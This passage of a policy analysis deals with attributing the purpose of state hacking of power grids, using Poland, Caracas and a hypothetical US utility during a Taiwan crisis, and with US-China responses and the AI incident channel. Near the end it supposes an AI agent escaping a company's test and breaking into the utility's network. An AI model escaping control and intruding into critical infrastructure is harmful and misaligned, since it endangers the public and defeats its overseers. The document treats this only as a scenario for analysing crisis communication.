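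Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, linked Russian secret services to the attack on 15 January, according to Firstpost's *Poland PM sees clear Russian hand in December assault on energy grid* (2026). Investigators disagreed over which service was responsible. ESET and Dragos suspected Sandworm with moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News (2026). CERT Polska found that the hijacked servers and routers used in the attack largely matched those of Static Tundra, a group the FBI associates with Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. It saw some resemblance between the wiper and Sandworm's tools, but too little to identify the author, and it left open whether Sandworm had played a part. A second wiper, used at the manufacturer, did not help with attribution because a language model had probably written most of it.

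The British government and the European Union formally blamed Center 16 in July 2026, more than six months after the attack, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. Russia denies carrying out such operations.

The dispute over whether the hackers were Sandworm or Static Tundra mattered little for which country to blame, but it matters for judging intent. Sandworm had a long record of destructive attacks. Static Tundra, also called Dragonfly, had spent years breaking into energy companies, including American ones, with no publicly reported destruction. An analyst who predicted the hackers' behaviour from their record would have been right if they were Sandworm but wrong if they were Static Tundra. Volt Typhoon's record of causing no outages is likewise an uncertain guide to its intent.

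Hackers also attacked a second heat and power plant that morning, which supplies about 50,000 people. They stopped the controllers that ran a steam turbine and a water treatment system, and locked the staff out with a new password. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the staff assumed that a contractor had made a mistake, and they reported the failure only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day, and it might otherwise have accepted the staff's explanation.

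The investigation took more than three months. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, staff had restored the controllers to factory settings, which got the plant running quickly but deleted the logs. The hackers had ruined the device they had entered through. Investigators reconstructed the route partly because a router at a wind farm happened to run old software that kept its event log through a reset. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* dates the public account to August 2026, though in January the Polish government's *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure* (2026) had already mentioned attacks on two heat and power plants.

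The hackers had reached this plant from the wind farm. The only direct connection between the two sites was a private mobile data network, owned by a grid operator, that let any device on it contact any other. Defenders who found the intruders at the wind farm would naturally have assumed the hackers were interested in wind power. The engineer at the invented utility would likewise need to find out which other organisations an intruder could reach from her network before she drew conclusions from the utility's customer list.

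CERT Polska established from the malware and the lack of a ransom demand that the hackers wanted to cause destruction, but it could not establish why Russia would want to do this to a NATO member in that particular week. British officials spoke of attempts to sow chaos, which is as much a guess about motive as a finding. A senior Polish minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout, whereas CERT Polska judged that even the loss of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid.

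### Caracas, January 2026

Parts of Caracas lost power early on 3 January 2026, as American forces flew in to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. The purpose of the outage was clear by morning, but its cause is still disputed, largely because the American officials who spoke publicly were vague and those who gave details did so anonymously.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| "A certain expertise" had turned off most of the city's lights | President Trump, publicly |
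| Cyber Command and Space Command had helped by "layering different effects" | General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, publicly |
| An attack had knocked out substations around the city | Corpoelec, the state power company, publicly |
| Missiles had damaged the substations | The Venezuelan government, publicly |
| A cyberattack had cut the power | Unnamed people briefed on the operation |
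| The same attack had let the Americans restore the power | Unnamed US officials |

Neither Trump nor Caine said that hackers had cut the power. On the day of the raid, The Boston Globe's *Inside the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026) reported the anonymous claim about a cyberattack. *Cyberattack in Venezuela demonstrated precision of U.S. capabilities* (Barnes and Kurmanaev, 2026) later added the claim about restoring the power. At a Senate hearing that month, Brigadier General Ryan Messer described a new military cell that plans cyber operations alongside others. Defense One's (2026) report of the hearing mentions the blackout in its own words, not as part of his testimony. DefenseScoop reports that a defence official at the hearing declined to discuss details of the Venezuelan operation.

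CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* gives good reasons to doubt that a cyberattack caused the power outages. Videos and photographs show bullet holes, wrecked equipment and oil leaks at Venezuelan substations, and the outlet counted at least three damaged sites. Experts who studied the images thought the damage alone could explain the outages. Neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had confirmed a cyberattack as the cause.

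Experts drew opposite conclusions from how quickly power returned. Gary Barlet, a former US Air Force cyber officer, pointed out in Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) that several substations had power again within two hours, which he thought unlikely if someone had bombed them. Experts who spoke to CyberScoop thought outages of a couple of hours were consistent with physical damage, because they would expect power to return within minutes after a pure cyberattack.

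Hackers could have caused the short outages during Maduro's capture, and gunfire the long ones. SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro's capture substantiated* relays a report that power returned within minutes in part of the city but stayed off for up to three days near the military base where the Americans seized him. Mark Montgomery, a retired US admiral, also suggested to CyberScoop that a cyberattack came first, so that more of the missiles would get through. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber official, raised another possibility in Axios, that spies or Venezuelan accomplices had thrown the switches.

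The poor state of the Venezuelan grid makes it harder to tell whether a cyberattack caused a blackout. When most of the country lost power in 2019, Maduro blamed an American cyberattack, but RUSI notes that most experts blamed decay and a fire that had destroyed transmission lines. Dragos's head of intelligence told Axios that proving a cyberattack in 2026 would require data that Corpoelec might not have.

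RUSI considers it almost certain that the United States had access to Venezuelan networks for intelligence before the raid, but it is unknown whether it used that access to cut the power. If a Venezuelan engineer had found American hackers in the grid in November 2025, spying, economic pressure over oil and preparation for an attack would all have been plausible explanations. The raid that followed would not have shown which of these was the hackers' original purpose.

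### How the purpose became known

The table compares how people learned what each operation was for. It leaves out the explosion at Natanz, which was probably not a cyberattack.

| Operation | Effect | How the purpose became known | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Broken centrifuges | From the code | About five months after discovery |
| Nitro Zeus | None | From participants who spoke to film-makers and reporters | About six years |
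| Implants in Russia's grid | None known | From officials who spoke to reporters | Unknown |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Blackout of up to six hours | From the conflict with Russia, though the motive is unsettled | Days to blame Russia |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Blackout of about an hour | From the conflict, and later the code | Almost three years to recognise the attempted damage |
| Ukraine, April 2022 | None, as defenders stopped it | From the code and the war | Days |
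| Ukraine, October 2022 | Blackout of unknown length | From the missile strikes | The same day |
| Poland, 2025 | Lost contact with farms, one turbine stopped | Destructive aim from the malware, motive unsettled | A month for the main report |
| Caracas, 2026 | Local blackouts | From the raid | The same day |

Technical evidence alone identified the purpose in one of the nine cases, Stuxnet. In Poland and in the Ukrainian cases of 2016 and April 2022, it showed what the hackers were trying to break but did not establish their political reason. Fighting made the reason obvious in October 2022, as did a raid in Caracas. For the two operations that consisted only of access, the public could learn the purpose only from people who knew the plans.

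These two cases most resemble Volt Typhoon, and in neither did a defender publicly work out the purpose from what they found. The nine operations are also a biased sample. They became public because something broke or someone talked, so they can't show how often a state keeps access to a foreign grid for years without using it. None of the nine targeted an AI cluster, so they also can't show how common that motive is.

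Misjudging the motive would also have mattered less in most of these cases than it would between the United States and China. Ukraine was already fighting Russia, and American helicopters were already over Caracas, so misreading the power cuts could hardly have started either conflict. Poland could spend a month on its first report and wait half a year for its allies to assign blame, because the heating stayed on and no Russian army was moving towards its border.

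Only the implants in Russia's grid involved two nuclear powers. Neither government reported an outage, and no military crisis between them forced a quick decision. In the other cases, none of the governments that suffered a blackout had nuclear weapons. If an American base lost power while Chinese ships were gathering near Taiwan, officials would also have to ask whether the outage threatened the communications that control US nuclear forces.

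## Responding to an ambiguous intrusion during a Taiwan crisis

Suppose the engineer at the invented utility reports her intruder in a week when Chinese warships are gathering around Taiwan. Tests show he can open the breakers at the substation that feeds both the naval base and the AI campus. Nobody has found a payload, and the power is still on. Officials in Washington must respond without knowing what the access is for. Some of their options would help whatever the motive, while others make sense only if the officials have guessed it correctly.

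### The options

| Response | What Beijing learns | What the defender gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the intruder | Nothing, unless he notices | Safety, because he keeps his access |
| Evict him quietly | That someone found this foothold | The chance to see what he does next |
| Expose the intrusion | Which methods and relays investigators can recognise | Secrecy, and some freedom to back down |
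| Warn Beijing privately | That Washington knows about the access and takes it seriously | The advantage of knowing secretly |
| Retaliate | Which Chinese networks the United States can reach | That access, and perhaps access elsewhere |
| Treat the find as warning of an attack | That American forces are on alert | Time, money and calm, if no attack comes |

Watching the intruder offers the best chance of learning his motive, because he may go on to study equipment that serves only one of the two customers. But he may open the breakers before his motive is clear. Staff could reduce that risk by switching the breakers to local control, which blocks remote commands, while still letting him read files on the office network. However, he might notice the change, and the utility would need people at the substation around the clock.

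Evicting the intruder makes both customers safer, but it also reveals to his superiors that someone has found him. If Washington evicted Chinese hackers from dozens of utilities in the same week, Beijing might conclude that the United States was clearing its networks before a fight. It might then use its remaining access before losing that too.

Publicly exposing an intrusion helps other utilities find the same hackers. But if a president told the public that China was preparing to black out a naval base, it would be hard to explain a week later that the hackers had only been targeting an AI training run.

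Washington could privately warn Beijing that it would treat any outage at the base as an attack on its forces, whatever the motive. A Chinese official who wanted only to stop the campus would then know not to do it through this substation. But the warning would have to reach that official, and Beijing would probably deny having any access.

The choice of retaliation depends heavily on the intruder's motive. Disrupting a Chinese AI cluster might seem a proportionate response to attempted AI sabotage. But if the access was intended for a war over Taiwan, the same response would start a second dispute, over AI, during the Taiwan crisis.

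War games suggest that American officials would hesitate to retaliate even after serious damage. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran several games about cyberattacks on infrastructure (report reproduced in The Republic of Agora, 2025). In one scenario, a cyberattack by Iran's Revolutionary Guard breached the Hoover Dam and killed thousands, and US intelligence identified the attacker with high confidence. After each game, players gave mixed answers when asked whether the country was at war. The researchers expect players to choose a strong military response only after many deaths, though they ran too few games to separate the effects of casualties, attribution and the adversary's strength. A foothold that has harmed nobody is unlikely to bring military retaliation by itself.

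Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) describes a CSIS exercise from July 2026 in which members and staff of two House committees weighed responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. In the exercise that CSIS's *Red Kraken* analyses, the attacker adapted to each defensive choice and moved towards whatever the defenders had left unprotected. It first disrupted systems, then corrupted the information that officials used for decisions, including training data and the inputs to AI models. CSIS concluded that Beijing could slow American mobilisation in this way and still keep its purpose ambiguous. The hackers in this game tampered with training data to win a confrontation over Taiwan, though an investigator who found the tampering might naturally think of a race for superintelligence.

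### How likely an attack has to be

Officials in a crisis can't wait until they are sure. A standard result in decision theory gives the probability above which they should act as if an attack were coming.

Let p be the probability that the find is a warning of war. L_false is the loss from a false alarm, in which officials treat the find as a warning and no attack comes. L_miss is the loss from a missed attack, meaning the extra harm they suffer because they did not prepare. For simplicity, correct decisions cost nothing. The expected losses are then:

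treating the find as a warning: (1 − p) × L_false

not treating it as a warning: p × L_miss

Officials should treat the find as a warning when the second figure is larger than the first, that is, when p × L_miss > (1 − p) × L_false. Collecting the terms that contain p gives the threshold:

p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

If a missed attack is nine times as bad as a false alarm, defenders should act as if war were coming whenever the chance that an intrusion is war preparation exceeds 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. After finding a payload for the AI cluster, the analyst put that chance at 25% and thought AI-project sabotage three times as likely. She should still act as if war were coming, because 25% is above the threshold.

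The rule also shows when more evidence about motive is worth having. Her odds of war to sabotage are 1 to 3, and the threshold is 1 to 9, so a new clue would change the decision only if it were at least three times as likely under sabotage as under war preparation.

The 25% is the chance that China keeps the access for use in a war, but p should be the chance that an attack is coming. If officials thought there was a 30% chance that China would use a wartime foothold that month, the probability of an attack through this one would be 0.25 × 0.30, or 7.5%, which is below the threshold. In a quiet year the chance of use might be 1%, so even officials who were certain that a foothold was for war would have no reason to put forces on alert.

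A single threshold for all precautions is also too crude, because acting on a false alarm does far less damage with some precautions than with others. The losses in the table are invented, and the third column includes only the harm that each response would prevent.

| Response | Loss if no attack is coming | Loss prevented if one is | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset passwords and run the base on its own generators | 1 | 99 | 1% |
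| Put forces on alert and move ships out of port | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Disable Chinese military networks first | 900 | 100 | 90% |

At a probability of 25%, officials should take the first two steps and rule out the third. Two officials who disagree about the motive could therefore agree on most of what to do that night.

The rule leaves out the option of waiting a few hours for better information, which is sometimes the best choice. Waiting helps only if the information arrives in time, and games suggest that it may not. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on seven two-hour games about a Chinese campaign that exploited public anger over AI and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players, who included former federal officials, struggled to establish who was responsible and choose a response soon enough to be useful. In an earlier report from the same series, Smith,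 Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) found that participants facing a different AI crisis wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place beforehand. A plan could include the thresholds, so that officials would not have to debate them for the first time during the crisis.

### When a false alarm costs as much as a miss

The 10% threshold depends on the assumption that a miss is nine times worse. Critics can attack it from both sides.

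An attack that officials miss may do less harm than they fear. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) reviews why publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations, although Sulmeyer thinks AI may change some of those reasons. The US intelligence community expects transport disruption in a Taiwan war to be recoverable. But RAND researchers warn that damage to one kind of infrastructure can spread to others and across regions, and that policymakers would quickly have to choose which emergencies to deal with first.

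The more serious objection is that responding to a false alarm could start the war the response was meant to guard against. If American ships leave port and bombers go on alert, Beijing may think that Washington has decided to intervene, or even to strike first.

Suppose an alert causes a loss of 10 in itself, as in the table, and also carries a 5% chance of provoking a war that would not otherwise have happened. If that war would cause a loss of 1,600, the expected loss from the alert rises by 80, to 90. A missed attack also causes a loss of 90, so the threshold is now 50%, and an official who puts the probability of an attack at 25% should hold back, even though the same official should issue the alert if it carried no risk of war.

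Supporters of an early alert can reply that a missed attack also risks escalation. A president who lost a base's power without warning, and feared for the nuclear forces next, might escalate further than one who was prepared. Adding that risk to L_miss would lower the threshold again. Nobody can measure either risk well enough to say where the threshold lies, but the danger of escalation is a reason to prefer precautions that Beijing can't mistake for the start of an attack. Running a naval base on its own generators would not alarm Beijing the way sending a fleet to sea might.

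*خطأ خوارزمي قد يشعل حرباً.. الذكاء الاصطناعي يختبر أمن العلاقات الأمريكية الصينية*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan that relays an analysis in The National Interest, describes a false alarm on 26 September. An AI-assisted intelligence report misidentified a Chinese ship in the Middle East and stated that it was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials learned that the report was wrong. The account has a single source and deserves caution. If it is accurate, officials caught the error because they still had time to check the report before acting, which they might not have had in a fast-moving crisis.

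### What Washington has said about attacks on infrastructure

Chinese leaders deciding whether to use their access would have to guess how Washington would respond. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration's public statement of nuclear policy, said the United States might consider using nuclear weapons in extreme circumstances, which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on civilian populations or infrastructure, and attacks on nuclear forces or their command and warning systems. The Biden administration's 2022 review dropped the reference to infrastructure. It kept nuclear weapons as a deterrent to nuclear attack and to a "narrow range" of other attacks with very serious consequences, but did not specify whether an attack that caused a blackout could qualify.

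Both reviews focus on the effects of an attack. Neither treats the discovery of hackers in a power company's network as a reason to consider nuclear weapons, and neither makes an exception for an attacker with a limited purpose. If China caused a catastrophic blackout to stop an AI project, it would still have attacked American infrastructure. Its motive would matter to a president trying to predict the next attack, but China could not rely on it as an excuse.

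In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promises harsher consequences for adversaries that hack the United States and says it may respond outside cyberspace. The strategy does not specify which intrusions would bring which response. This leaves the president free to choose, but Beijing cannot tell from the strategy whether the United States would respond if China gained access to a network without disrupting it.

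In the most concrete recent step, President Trump declared a national emergency on 26 August 2026 over foreign equipment in the bulk-power system, meaning the power stations, high-voltage lines and control systems that keep the grid running. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) warns that such equipment might contain digital backdoors that give a foreign country remote access. The White House numbers the order 14420, while the Federal Register's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* numbers it 14421.

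The order prohibits new purchases and installations of equipment linked to certain foreign entities if the energy secretary finds that they carry an undue risk of sabotage, unauthorised access or interrupted supply, or otherwise threaten national security. It doesn't name China, but Reed Smith's *Executive Order 14420 Restricts Foreign Equipment in the U.S. Bulk-Power System*, a law firm's summary, notes that the covered entities include it. The energy secretary may also make utilities isolate, disconnect or replace equipment already installed, after considering whether that would make the supply less reliable. The detailed rules are due by 24 December 2026.

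The order links the two kinds of target at the invented utility. It says that data centres, artificial intelligence and defence production have made the country more dependent on electricity and increased the damage a successful attack would do, but it does not suggest that anyone would attack the grid to stop AI.

The order would do little about this intruder, who used a stolen password. The flaws that Volt Typhoon has exploited were often in equipment from American companies, which the order doesn't cover unless some other part of the supply chain is suspect. It also excludes local distribution lines, though it would cover the substation if the lines there carry at least 69,000 volts. In a crisis, an emergency order to disconnect Chinese-made equipment could alarm Beijing, which might see it as preparation for war.

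### How Beijing might read American access

Chinese officials could face the same puzzle if a grid operator in northern China found American hackers in a substation that supplied both an AI cluster and an air base.

Beijing has more reason to suspect AI sabotage than Washington does. Since October 2022 the United States has openly restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and three Americans proposed MAIM. A Chinese analyst might therefore start by judging war preparation 4 times as likely as AI sabotage, compared with 20 times for the American analyst in the earlier example. If the substation's link to an AI cluster again tripled the odds of sabotage, the odds would be only 4 to 3 in favor of war preparation. Other evidence would make war preparation seem more likely. American officials have described plans to disable Iran's grid and code placed inside Russia's, and in both cases the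 stated purpose was to prepare for a possible conflict.

China's public accusations against the NSA have mostly been about spying and damage to infrastructure. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people they described as NSA operatives and accused them of hacking the Asian Winter Games, as well as energy, transport, water and communications organisations in the surrounding province.

On 19 October 2025, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, made a more detailed accusation that the NSA had targeted the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which produces the country's standard time. In the ministry's account, the NSA began in March 2022 by exploiting a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to spy on the centre's staff. It used stolen logins to enter the centre's computers in April 2023, then used 42 hacking tools against several internal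 networks between August 2023 and June 2024. The ministry said the hackers had also tried to reach a high-precision timing system and plant a means of disabling it later.

That is an accusation of prepositioning, and it closely resembles the American account of Volt Typhoon. Power grids, telecom networks, banks and armed forces all need precise time, so the ability to disable the centre might serve several purposes. The ministry described the operation as a threat to communications, finance, electricity and transport, and did not single out AI.

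Outsiders can't verify much of this. Chinese authorities published technical details of the tools, but readers have to trust the ministry about who used them, much as readers of the Volt Typhoon advisories have to trust Washington. The US embassy did not directly address the accusation and instead called China the most persistent cyber threat to American networks. Beijing also had an obvious interest in answering the Volt Typhoon charges with a similar one. Even if the ministry exaggerated, its statement is a good guide to how Chinese officials would describe American access in a crisis, and they would probably call it preparation for an attack.

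The location of China's data centres could make it more dangerous for China to misread an intrusion. A national programme steers new data centres to inland regions such as Gansu and Inner Mongolia, where land and electricity are cheap. In 2021 researchers studying satellite images found fields of new missile silos in the same two regions. The silos may well have their own power supplies, and there is no public evidence that they share substations with AI clusters. But a Chinese general who heard that American hackers were in Gansu's grid might think of the missiles before the data centres. Supporters of MAIM recommend building data centres in remote places to protect civilians, but that would not help if the country also kept its nuclear weapons there.

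Both governments could apply the same decision rule and drive each other past its threshold. Suppose each acts when it puts the chance of an attack by the other above 10%. American officials put the chance of a Chinese attack at 12% and send their ships to sea. Beijing, which had put the chance of an American attack at 8%, sees the ships leave, raises its estimate to 15% and puts its own forces on alert. American analysts then treat the Chinese alert as new evidence that war is coming and raise their estimate again. Each side has reacted sensibly to what it saw, but the American estimate rose the second time mainly because the United States had sent its ships to sea.

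### RAND's Breakwater game

The probability that anyone would sabotage an AI project is the least well-supported estimate in all these calculations, because no government is known to have done it. RAND has begun to study the question with a game called Breakwater, which *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* introduced in April 2026.

In RAND's game, the United States and China race to develop more advanced AI. Either might attack parts of its rival's AI industry, using cyber operations, military force or other means outside normal peacetime policy, to secure a lead or keep the other from reaching AGI first. RAND wants to learn when competitors would do this, how their beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable over time. It describes its findings as initial observations and hypotheses from early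 plays, which are too little evidence for an analyst to estimate how likely real governments are to launch such attacks.

Breakwater examines the attacker's decision, whereas the utility's engineer has to recognise the preparations for an attack. If experienced officials playing the game often chose to sabotage a rival's AI, an analyst would have some reason to start from prior odds of 10 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. The game would not justify a much larger change, because players risk nothing real when they order an attack.

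Game theory gives a firmer answer, but it relies on stronger assumptions. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. The United States and China would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but they sabotage each other in the model. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Sabotage is rational for governments with the payoffs assumed in the model, but the model doesn't show that Chinese or American leaders see their choices that way.

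In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments are more likely to miscalculate. An intrusion discovered this year would fall in that period. Neither side could be confident how close the other was to AGI, so neither could judge how strong the other's motive for sabotage was.

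### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

Governments have agreed on rules that could reduce the danger, but the rules cover attacks better than they cover gaining access to a system. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans and Chinese, adopted voluntary norms, and the General Assembly called on all members to be guided by them. Under one norm, a state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that breaks its international obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public.

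If Chinese hackers cut the power to an American town in peacetime, they would almost certainly violate this norm, whether their target was the base or the campus. But the intruder at the utility has damaged nothing and impaired no service, so Beijing could argue that the norm has not been violated. The norm is also less useful once war has started, because the law of armed conflict allows attacks on some infrastructure that serves military forces, subject to limits that protect civilians.

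A norm against gaining access to power grid controls would help much more, because a defender could treat any such intrusion as a violation without working out its purpose. But both countries would have to give up access they may want in a war, and neither could check that the other had done so. Each already accuses the other of doing what the norm would prohibit.

Under another of the 2015 norms, states should consider all relevant information about an incident, including its wider context and the difficulty of attribution. In a Taiwan crisis, however, that context would push officials towards the worst interpretation. The UN has also set up a directory of official contacts for cyber incidents, so an American official would at least know whom to call.

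### The channel for AI incidents

Washington and Beijing have been working on a more direct line of communication. In November 2024, their leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, an early step that RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) considers a modest basis for further talks. When the leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, they told their representatives to set up a channel for more discussions of AI, according to CNAS (2026).

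On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" with China for AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). It also announced a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of what both governments would now call superintelligence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was due to meet by November.

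Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) notes that the White House announced the channel without specifying who would run it or which incidents would require its use. Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two sides were discussing a mechanism for risks such as uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Prepositioning by Chinese or American government hackers would fall outside that description.

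Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to have a similarly narrow purpose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger a notification. Both governments would first need to require their AI companies to report such incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident had to be to trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thought that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

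Progress since September has been slow. At a gala in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the governments had begun the dialogue and were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious AI incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) and *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

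If the intruder at the utility was an AI agent that had escaped from a Chinese company's test, Beijing could report the escape within hours once the channel works. But it could also falsely report an escape to cover its own hacking. Suppose Beijing would report a real escape 90% of the time, and would falsely report one 45% of the time if its own hackers were responsible. A report would then only double the odds that the intruder was an escaped agent rather than Chinese hackers. Triolo thinks the channel could survive high tension if both sides protected the sensitive information they exchanged, but Beijing might not want to reveal how its most capable agents work to a country it might soon be fighting.

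Some Chinese and American experts have proposed measures better suited to a military crisis. According to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University suggested a military hotline during talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University. Either side could use it to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Sisson proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Neither government has formally adopted these ideas.

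The option to say "still under investigation" might be the most useful part, because Beijing could use it without confessing or inventing an explanation, and it would give both sides a reason to wait. But it would work only if Beijing answered the call. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023.
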